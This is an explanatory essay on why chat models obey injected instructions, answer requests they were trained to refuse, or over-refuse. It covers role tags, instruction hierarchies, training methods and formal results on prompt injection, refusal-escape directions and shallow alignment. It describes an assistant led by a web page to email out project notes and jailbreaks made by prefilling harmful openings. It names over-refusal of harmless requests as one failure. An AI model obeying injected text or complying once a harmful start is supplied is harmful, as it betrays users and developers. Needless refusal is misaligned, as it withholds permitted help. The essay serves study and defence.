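# Where instruction-following and refusal failures in language models originate

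## How a chat model receives instructions and learns to refuse

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. A chat model, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that its developer has trained further to hold a conversation, carry out instructions and decline some requests, such as one for help with building a weapon. Chat models do not follow instructions or refuse requests reliably. One may carry out a command that a stranger hid in an email it was asked to summarise, or ignore a rule set by the company running the service. It may answer a request it should have refused, or refuse a harmless question because of one alarming word. Researchers disagree about where these failures come from, and the proposed causes range from the basic design of the network to the way a company connects the model to its products. To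 understand the evidence, a reader needs some idea of what the model receives when a person types a request and what each stage of training changes.

### One exchange as a single sequence

A company might run an assistant for its staff with a system text, a standing instruction placed before every conversation, that forbids sharing project details with outsiders. When an employee asks for a summary of a web page, the model calls a browsing tool, which returns the page. The employee's screen keeps these texts separate, but the model receives the system text, the request and the page as one string.

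OpenAI's (2025) guide to the Harmony format for its downloadable gpt-oss models shows such strings in full. Every message begins with a special marker and a short header that names the role: system, developer, user, assistant, or the name of a tool. A second marker ends the header, the content follows, and a third marker closes the message. (Harmony's developer message contains what most people call the system prompt, so "system text" here covers both the system and developer messages.) The messages follow one another with nothing between them, and the string ends just after the opening of an assistant message, so the likely continuation is a reply.

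Software then cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The markers are also tokens. In Harmony, the one that opens a message is number 200006 and the one that closes it is 200007. A marker and a role name together form a role tag. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), developers intend the tags to convey that user text comes from outside and needs a response, that reasoning text is the model's own working and can be acted on, and that tool text is material to use but never to obey. The provider controls the tags, but whoever wrote the web page controls all the text between them.

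The network that processes the tokens is a transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. It first looks up an embedding for each token, a learned list of numbers (512 of them in the original), and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Each layer has a step called attention, which moves information between positions, and a small network that works on each position alone. For attention, the layer computes three vectors at every position $i$ from the current list: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The result at position $i$ is a weighted sum of values,

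$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one. A mask removes all later positions from the sum, so each token draws only on itself and on what came before. Several such sums, or heads, run side by side in each layer.

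When the model is about to write the first word of the summary, the sum includes the company's rule, the employee's request and every token of the web page. The formula has no term for a role. The tags occupy positions in the sum like all the other text, so they can alter the lists of numbers for the text that follows them in whatever way the network learned during training.

After the last layer, a final step turns the list of numbers at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, so the model's own output becomes part of its input. The model generates a refusal one token at a time, like any other reply.

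The list of numbers for a token at a given layer is its hidden state, and much of the later evidence comes from reading or altering hidden states. We can think of a hidden state as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a line along which to measure or push the point. For example, moving the point along the refusal direction makes refusal more or less likely. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. In their study of role confusion, where a model internally treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, Ye and colleagues train probes to predict which of five roles a token's tag assigns to it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have picked up something else that goes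 along with the label. User text, for example, has a user tag and also tends to look like a question, so a careless probe for the tag can end up detecting questions.

### Which instructions count

Developers rank the roles by authority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) set out the rule that most later work follows: system text outranks user text when instructions conflict, and models should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has more levels. In the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), root rules, which come only from the document itself, rank highest, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then by guidelines that context alone can override. Tool outputs, the assistant's own earlier messages and quoted text have no authority. OpenAI reorganised the document a year later, but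 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

The published orderings differ slightly at the bottom. The Harmony guide ranks assistant text above tool text, while the Model Spec gives authority to neither. A larger problem is that tags don't reliably separate instructions from data, so a filter that used tags alone would get some cases wrong. If an employee pastes a letter into a request, the letter becomes part of the user message, but as quoted text it should carry no authority. The employee can also tell the model to work through the checklist on a web page, and then the page's instructions do count, because a user has delegated authority to them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) formally defines a message as a piece of content paired with a privilege level, and treats whether it contains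 an instruction as dependent on the rest of the conversation. The same email can be plain information in one context and imply an order to share project details in another.

The model has to learn the ranking because it contains no separate program to enforce it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* compared training on examples of the hierarchy with just stating the rule in the system message, and found that training made the model much more robust. In some cases, combining the two worked best.

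### How training produces instruction-following and refusal

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the network to raise the probability it gives to each actual next token in an enormous collection of text. This amounts to minimising $-\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

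Base models can still follow instructions to some extent, though. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared OpenAI's base model GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained further. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so a good prompt closed part of the gap without further training.

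Post-training is everything after pretraining, and the InstructGPT recipe is still the easiest one to learn it from. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning, the objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of requests followed by good replies. In current chat models, this stage also teaches the conversation format, including role tags, and the examples can include polite refusals of harmful requests.

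The second step replaces demonstrations with comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The team then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The team assumed that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the score of the preferred response and lowers the score of the other.

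The scores depend on the raters' judgments, and in this project the raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also asked them to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished model, because the hard question of when to refuse had been left for later work. InstructGPT is therefore a poor guide to how models are now trained to refuse, although it explains the method well.

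In the third step the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

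Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd responses that get undeservedly high scores, or collapse onto a few responses that always score well.

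The objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal RLHF, in other words, reweights what the reference model would already have written. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Actual training only approximates this.

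Later methods change parts of the recipe. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula above so that the developer can fit the model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Tulu 3* (2024) added a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. In the version that *STAR-1* (2025) describes, each training example contains a request, a chain of reasoning and a final answer, and the policies cover eight categories of harm.

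The term "RLHF" hardly describes the sequence of training stages a recent model can go through. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents a family of models whose data and intermediate versions from every stage are public. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), its instruction-following variant went through pretraining, two further stages of base-model training, supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, supervised fine-tuning on instructions, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. None of these stages involves fitting a separate reward model to human comparisons. When people blame "RLHF" for a failure, they often mean post-training as a whole, and the difference affects what an experiment can show.

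Post-training also may not cover every role equally. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss did not get the same safety training for its reasoning text as for its final answers, and advises developers not to show the reasoning to users.

### The four failures

Against this background the failures have fairly exact definitions. The company's assistant can illustrate each of them.

- Obeying data: the web page contains a line telling the assistant to email the employee's project notes to an outside address, and the model does it. Nobody with authority asked for that.
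- Ignoring a valid instruction: the employee asks for a draft to an outside client with the project details in it, and the model writes it despite the company's rule. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes such cases as the model giving too much internal weight to the lower-priority request. Dropping a user's own instruction counts too, if nothing of higher rank conflicts with it.
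- Answering a request it should refuse: the employee asks for working instructions for a dangerous weapon and gets them.
- Over-refusal: the page is a history of poisons in detective fiction, and the model declines to summarise it.

The middle two can coincide, since a developer may write a refusal rule into the system text. All four also depend on some standard of correct behaviour. Under the Model Spec, the model should follow users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safe partial answer. Another developer may define those categories differently, so the same reply can be a failure in one product and correct in another.

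The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" each apply to more than one item on this list. A jailbreak is a rewording or addition that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection is text from a low-authority source that the model obeys as if it came from a higher one. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes both in terms of rank: in a jailbreak the user's text overrides the instruction to be safe, and in a prompt injection a tool's output overrides the user. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, and may never see the injected text. The categories overlap when a user writes something that imitates system text, and Ye and colleagues count that kind of jailbreak as a prompt injection. Failures can also happen without an attacker, as is nearly always the case with over-refusal.

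### Four places to look for a cause

If the assistant emails the project notes to a stranger because it followed an instruction on a web page, each of the four candidate origins could explain the failure.

One possible source of these failures is the architecture. The network processes the text of a page and a company's rule in the same weighted sums, and it has no separate input for commands. Another possible source is pretraining. Requests and orders appear in every sort of document on the internet, often followed by replies, with no role tags to show whose orders count. A model also picks up most of the dangerous knowledge that it later has to withhold from this text.

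Post-training might cause these failures because the demonstrations, comparisons and rewards included too few examples of commands hidden in tool output, or because they taught something narrower than the developer intended. Shallow alignment, the finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, is an example of the second problem.

Deployment covers what happens after the developer finishes training. The company let a model that reads public web pages send email without anyone's approval. It might also have pasted the page into a user message, which would have given the page the same authority as the user's instructions. Some apparent disobedience happens because the model doesn't have the instruction. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still has.

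These explanations can all be true of the same email. For prevention, a cause is anything that would have stopped the failure if it had been different, and a failure may have several. A different network, different training data, or a confirmation box before the email went out might each have stopped it.

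## Mathematical arguments about the architecture

If the transformer architecture made instruction-following and refusal failures unavoidable, better training could reduce them but never eliminate them. Several groups have tried to prove claims like this about prompt injection and jailbreaks. The theorems depend heavily on their assumptions, and at most they rule out perfect protection.

### Code and data in shared memory

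Many of these arguments start from an old problem in computer security. A conventional computer keeps programs and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies data that spills out of its allotted space, and the processor runs some of it as a program. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) write that engineers took about three decades to contain this problem. One remedy was a hardware setting that marks regions of memory as data that must never be run, but language models have no such setting. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes the shared context window as a property of the interface, not a bug in any one model.

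The comparison is weaker for models with reserved role tags. Pant and colleagues treat tags as forgeable because an attacker can type a marker's text into a web page. The forgery works only if the software converts that text into the real marker token, and a provider can prevent that. The page then can't contain a real tag, so a few lines of code could identify the source of every token without error.

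So the label can be reliable, but nothing in the model enforces it. Hardware blocks the execution of anything in a marked region, while a transformer has only a learned tendency to follow its labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing role labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Pant and colleagues use the comparison with hardware as motivation and do not include it in their formal proof.

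### The inseparability theorem

The proof concerns a property that Pant and colleagues call semantic-faithful control. They split the input into a trusted prefix $s$, such as the company's rule, and untrusted text $u$, such as the web page. Among the model's possible outputs they single out control decisions: whether to refuse, whether to call a tool, which policy to apply and whether to write to memory. Let $C(s,u)$ be the model's probability distribution over those decisions, and let $u\equiv u'$ mean that two texts have the same meaning for the task. The property requires, for every $s$, $u$ and $u'$,

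$$u\equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; C(s,u)=C(s,u').$$

The assistant may decline to summarise a page because of its subject, but re-encoding the page or adding a meaningless string to it should not change the assistant's decision.

This property is an odd stand-in for "no prompt injection". It is too strict, since a refusal probability of 99.0% for one encoding and 99.1% for another already violates it. It is also too loose, because a model that obeyed every command on every web page, however encoded, would satisfy it, as would a model that refused everything. The paper describes the property as the minimum an agent needs, which may be right, but proving that a model can't guarantee it does not prove that injections will succeed.

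The first step of the proof asks how well anyone could tell from a hidden state whether a token came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted tokens are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose 90% of trusted tokens land in a region of hidden-state space where untrusted tokens never appear, 90% of untrusted tokens land in a region of their own, and the remaining 10% of each fall in the same place with the same spread. Then TV is 0.9 and the error is 5%, because the best classifier has to guess on a tenth of the tokens and gets half of those wrong.

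The distributions certainly overlap at the bottom of the network, where the word "the" has the same embedding in the company's rule and on the web page. But the model makes its decisions from hidden states higher up, after attention has mixed in the tags and the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues only assume that the distributions overlap there. Their supporting measurements on one model use a statistic that can fall short of its maximum even when two distributions are completely separate. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes could reliably tell instruction tokens from data tokens after several layers of an ordinary model with role markers. An attacker might still find text that blurs the difference. The theorem includes a bound for that case, but no proof of how far an attacker could raise the error.

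The second step is that attention's weighted sums include every earlier token, so untrusted text always enters the calculation behind a control decision. Pant and colleagues note that a model that excluded this text would be useless because it couldn't read the page. For the same reason, the step proves little. Any system that summarises web pages has to let them influence its output, and this influence doesn't show that the pages can command the system.

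The last step of the proof is that a text has unlimited rewordings and encodings, but training covers only finitely many, so correct decisions on the training examples don't guarantee correct decisions on the rest. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the property fails for some encoding outside the training set, as the proof concludes, because a model can still decide correctly on a case it wasn't trained on. This step also has little to do with transformers, since it applies to any system that learns from examples, such as a spam filter.

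The remaining claim is that training inside the shared network can't *guarantee* faithful control. Pant and colleagues say plainly that they don't mean defences are futile. Their result is equally consistent with a model that obeys one injection in ten and a model that obeys one in a billion, so it can't be used to estimate failure rates. In their own small test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques, although the wording and length of the replies changed. Earlier attacks they cite are better evidence that real models violate the property. In those attacks, adding a meaningless string to a harmful request turned refusal into compliance.

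*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) contains a similar theorem. If a system uses only token content and the model's own computation to decide what counts as a command, some attacker text will pass as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". This is a weak claim, because a model that samples its words gives almost any reply at least a tiny probability.

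Pant and colleagues exempt systems that enforce the separation by construction:

- separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, which interact only through restricted interfaces;
- typed attention or hard masks, which block untrusted text from the computation that controls decisions;
- external policy engines, meaning software outside the model that decides whether a tool call or memory write goes ahead;
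- source tags that users can't write and that survive through every layer.

The policy engine matters most for the question of origins, because a company could add one to its existing model without changing the network. On the theorem's own terms, the company could therefore have prevented the email with the project notes at deployment, even if it could not have prevented the model's judgment about the page.

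An exempt design isn't necessarily safe, either. Pant and colleagues name ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data tokens, as an early example of an unforgeable tag. Yet Zverev and colleagues report that it cut average attack success on one benchmark only from 45.6% to 28.1%. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further by suppressing attention to untrusted text, and report attack success near zero.

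### Refusal-escape directions

Jailbreaks are a different problem because the user's request is legitimate input and the model only has to judge it correctly. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) ask whether changing a request can weaken refusal while the model still registers the request as harmful.

Let $X$ be the embeddings of a harmful request, and let $Y$ be a direction in the final hidden state that leads from refusing towards answering. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in $X$ into the resulting change in the final hidden state. Its transpose gives $J^{*}Y$, the change to the input that pushes hardest towards answering. Chen and colleagues assume that, close to $X$, only changes inside some subspace $\mathcal U(X)$ affect the model's interpretation of the harm. A refusal-escape direction is what remains of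 the push after removing that subspace:

$$R_Y(X)=P_{\mathcal U(X)^{\perp}}\big(J^{*}Y\big).$$

If the push were $(3,4)$ in two dimensions and the harm subspace were the first axis, the refusal-escape direction would be $(0,4)$. Where $R_Y(X)$ is zero, refusal depends only on the harm, at least for very small changes. A refusal-escape direction is a weakness in the continuous embedding space, but users can only type whole tokens, so there may be no prompt that reaches it.

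To find where these directions come from, Chen and colleagues trace $Y$ backwards through the network. At each step they split it into a part that lies in the harm subspace, carried forward to that layer, and a part that doesn't. Some of the first part leaks into the second as it passes back through a component. Adding up the leaks gives

$$R_Y=S_{\text{norm}}+S_{\text{attn}}+S_{\text{ff}}+S_{\text{res}}+S_{\text{final}}.$$

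The first four terms come from normalisation (which rescales each hidden state), attention, the feed-forward layers (small networks that work on each position alone) and residual connections (which add a component's input to its output). The final term is the mismatch at the top of the network between the direction for answering and the model's representation of harm. The sum follows exactly from the chain rule of calculus. It identifies where the contributions arise but does not prove that they must be large.

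In the trade-off theorem, the authors treat attention and the feed-forward layers as the parts that must cancel what normalisation, residual connections and the final mismatch generally contribute. Those same parts also have to produce good answers to harmless requests. The argument assumes that all the functions involved are analytic, which means that near every point a power series describes them exactly. The values of an analytic function on one interval determine its values everywhere, so if it equals $x^2$ between 0 and 1, it equals $x^2$ on the whole line. In the same way, if attention and the feed-forward layers cancel every refusal-escape direction across an open region of harmful inputs, their behaviour there determines their behaviour across the whole connected region around it, including the harmless inputs. If good answers to harmless requests require any different behaviour,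 no setting of the weights can both produce them and cancel those directions.

The argument rules out only the *exact* elimination of refusal-escape directions. An analytic function can approximate different behaviors in different regions as closely as we like. For example, $1/(1+e^{-1000x})$ is analytic, but it is below $10^{-43}$ for all $x < -0.1$ and practically 1 for all $x > 0.1$. Similarly, a model could have negligible refusal-escape directions near harmful requests and lose almost nothing on harmless ones. Chen and colleagues accept that pushing the directions below some threshold may be enough in practice, and they don't prove that the harmful and harmless requirements conflict in every real model.

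The experiments cover five families of jailbreak and five aligned models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. For each combination of model and attack, they collected 100 pairs of a request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered, as judged by another model. In the first experiment, they padded the harmful request with blank embeddings to the length of the jailbreak, and a refusal-escape direction appeared where there had been none. But the baseline is zero by construction, because they defined the harm subspace as the push towards answering at the unpadded request. The padding added dimensions that this subspace didn't cover, so the increase is weak evidence about real prompts.

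The second experiment followed a straight line in embedding space from each refused request to its jailbreak. Refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the movement towards answering, and the final mismatch was the most consistent contributor. This fits the theory, but the harm subspace here has one dimension out of many thousands, so most edits to a prompt would probably fall almost entirely outside it. Comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones and with harmless edits would help to show how strongly the result supports the theory, and the paper leaves that comparison to future work.

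### Behaviour expectation bounds

An older argument doesn't depend on the architecture at all. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, and study the model's expected score after a given prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight $\alpha$, and a well-behaved one:

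$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. Each sentence that is typical of the bad component raises that component's log-odds by at least some amount $\kappa$ on average, where $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the KL divergence between the components per sentence. If the bad component also stays bad whatever the prompt, some prompt of about

$$\frac1\kappa\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log 4\Big)$$

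sentences brings the whole model's expected score within $\varepsilon$ of the bad component's. The logarithm makes this a short prompt. From experiments with Llama 2 models the authors estimate $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\kappa$ at 5 to 20. Taking 20 and 10, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bad component starts with a weight of about two in a billion, and three sentences are enough.

Common safeguards lengthen the prompt needed to cause a failure but do not make failure impossible. The required length grows in proportion to the length of a protective system prompt, and in a conversation the model's own well-behaved replies also increase it. Picking the best of $n$ responses adds only $\log n/\kappa$ sentences, which is less than one sentence for a thousand responses when $\kappa$ is 10.

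Any distribution can be split into two components, so the argument depends on two stronger assumptions, that the components stay distinguishable and that no prompt can make the bad one behave well. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a substitute for the bad component. Prompting the original model with text sampled from the copy made it behave badly within about three sentences, as the theory predicted, but they tested agreeableness and anti-immigration views, not help with weapons.

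If the argument holds, it points more to pretraining than to the transformer, since the components are attributed to different sources of training text. Ideal RLHF multiplies each response's probability by an exponential, which is never zero, so it wouldn't remove the bad component.

Later work has filled in some of what Wolf and colleagues' 2023 paper left out. They treated the network as a probability distribution, while Chen and colleagues' decomposition takes its internal structure into account. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a limit on what any alignment algorithm can achieve with a given base model and reward. Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt remains open. Their evidence suggesting it is that they estimated $\kappa$ to be five times smaller in the pretrained model than in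 the chat model.

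## Mathematical arguments about refusal training

Wolf and colleagues' mixture argument treats a response as a single unit, but shallow alignment is concentrated in a response's first few tokens. Three groups have tried to derive this pattern from how training works, and they disagree about the cause.

### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base models Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their aligned versions. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each. Then they gave the base and aligned models the same instruction and the same answer $y$, and at every position $k$ computed the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

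$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big).$$

The divergence between the aligned and base models was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. So once a harmful answer has begun, the aligned model predicts the rest much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues called this shallow alignment.

Much of the refusal behavior depended on stock opening phrases. Llama 2 Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with one of two phrases. Making the Llama base model begin with a refusal phrase reduced its rate of harmful responses, as judged by GPT-4, from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Llama 2 Chat almost never answered these instructions when it wrote the whole response itself, but it produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful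 answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens.

So pretraining had already taught the base model how to continue a refusal, and safety training mostly had to teach it to start one. Safety training also had to teach it when to start one, which is harder. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a test that started every response from Llama 3.1 8B with a refusal opening. The model then responded safely to 99.0% of the harmful requests on one benchmark, but its refusal rate on a set of harmless requests rose from 10% to 29%.

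Qi and colleagues suggest that training never covers responses that start by complying with a harmful request. People who write demonstrations don't write answers that begin giving harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning rewards responses the model itself produces, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to recover from.

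### Expected harm as a martingale

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns the observation into a theorem. Let $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for a complete response, and let

$$h_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t\big]$$

be the expected score after $t$ tokens, averaged over the ways the model might continue. These values form a martingale, which means that the average of $h_t$ over the possible next tokens equals $h_{t-1}$. A new token can raise or lower the expected harm, but the average change $\Delta_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$ is zero. The harm information at position $t$ is the average squared change,

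$$I_t=\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2],$$

and adding it up over all positions gives the total variance of the harm score. A position has a lot of harm information if the token there often decides whether the response turns out harmful.

Training lowers expected harm by gradient descent on the model's parameters $\theta$. Young starts from a standard identity, $\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}]=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y)]$. Here $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ equals its mean plus the sum of the changes $\Delta_s$, and $\log P_\theta(y)$ is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The gradient of one token's log-probability is called its score function, and moving the parameters in that direction makes the token more likely. The score function averages to zero over the possible tokens.

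Multiplying out the two sums gives a term for every pair of positions $s$ and $t$. If $s$ comes before $t$, then $\Delta_s$ is already a fixed number when token $t$ appears, and the score function averages to zero. If $s$ comes after $t$, then $\Delta_s$ averages to zero. Only the terms with $s=t$ remain:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t\mid y_{<t}}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

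The gradient at a position is therefore the covariance of expected harm with the score function. If the first $k$ tokens always determine the harm score, then after position $k$ the expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, so this covariance is zero. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. Positions beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm, however long training runs. If later tokens still slightly affect the harm score, the gradient is small instead of zero, and its squared length is at most $I_t$ times a bound on how sensitive the model's predictions are to its parameters.

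In a toy case we can calculate the result exactly. Suppose the first token settles everything: either it begins a refusal, with harm 0, or it begins to comply, with harm 1. The base model complies with probability 0.6, and training minimises $3\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}]$ plus the KL divergence from the base model. This is the usual RLHF objective with $-\mathrm{Harm}$ as the reward and $\beta=1/3$, so its exact solution multiplies the probability of every harmful response by $e^{-3}$ and rescales. The new probability of complying is

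$$\frac{0.6\,e^{-3}}{0.6\,e^{-3}+0.4}\approx\frac{0.030}{0.430}\approx 0.07.$$

Every response that starts by complying becomes less likely by the same factor, so the relative probabilities of these responses don't change. After a compliant first token, all later conditional probabilities are exactly those of the base model. The aligned model refuses 93% of the time, but anyone who can supply its first token can make it behave like the base model. The shallow model is the optimum for this objective, so a better optimiser wouldn't help. Young concludes that developers need a different objective.

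### When the opening doesn't settle the harm

A real chat model can begin to comply and then stop. To allow for this, suppose that after a compliant first token the base model continues with probability 0.7 and stops with probability 0.3, and that only continuing is harmful. The harm information is now about 0.118 at the first token and 0.126 at the second. The same objective lowers the probability of continuing after a compliant start from 0.7 to about 0.10, so in this case ideal RLHF would teach the model to recover.

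This second case is more realistic. Since every token has a nonzero probability, the model could still refuse at any point before it writes something harmful. Strictly speaking, the harm horizon then lies well beyond the opening words, and the zero-gradient theorem doesn't apply to the positions in between.

Recovery is hard to learn in practice because the model seldom needs it. Harm information is an average over the model's own responses, so the second token's share is the probability of a compliant start times 0.21. When that probability is 0.6, the share is 0.126. When it falls to one in a thousand, the share is about 0.0002, and almost no gradient is left to teach recovery, even though the optimum still includes it. These numbers illustrate Qi and colleagues' explanation, and they make shallow alignment look more like a result of too little training on recovery than a property of the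 objective.

Young's derivation of the final KL profile also assumes at first that training can adjust each position separately, whereas a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. An appendix drops this assumption, so training the first token also changes later predictions. Young proves that beyond the harm horizon these changes have zero covariance with expected harm, and predicts from this that aligned models will differ from base models at late positions without being any more likely to recover. But expected harm is constant beyond the horizon, so *any* change there has zero covariance with it, including one that makes refusal much more likely. Experiments are needed to determine whether refusal training spills over to later positions.

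### Autoregressive consistency

Young's theorem does not cover supervised fine-tuning on written refusals. This training has a loss at every token of the refusal, including the last. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that it still doesn't change the whole response, because the base model can already finish a refusal that someone else has started.

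They call this property autoregressive consistency. For any small $\epsilon$, there is a position after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The link to training is simple. When a token has probability $p$, the loss pushes up its logit (the model's raw score for it) with a strength of $1-p$. A first word that the base model considers unlikely, with $p=0.05$, gets a push of 0.95, while a later word with $p=0.99$ gets only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that each late token contributes at most

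$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

to the gradient, where $C$ bounds the sensitivity of the logits to the parameters. They show that late contributions stay small over a fixed number of sufficiently small steps, with $\epsilon$ growing slightly at each one. The argument covers both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

Measured probabilities fall short of the near-certainty that the argument assumes. Lyu and colleagues measured them for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. They describe this as a soft version of their assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where the same thought can be worded in many ways.

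That is true of prose, but it doesn't make the theorem informative. With $\epsilon=0.5$ the bound is $2C$, which is looser than the $\sqrt2\,C$ that holds without any assumption. The average push on a late token is half the maximum, and there are far more late tokens than early ones. For example, a Llama 2 Chat refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long. The combined push on the late tokens could easily exceed that on the opening ones.

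A weaker argument might still work. If training on late tokens mostly teaches the model to prefer one polite phrasing over another, their gradients could be large but have little to do with whether it refuses. The theorem does not establish whether this is the case. Even a strong gradient on the end of a refusal only teaches the model how to continue a refusal it has already begun, so it does not help when the response has a harmful opening.

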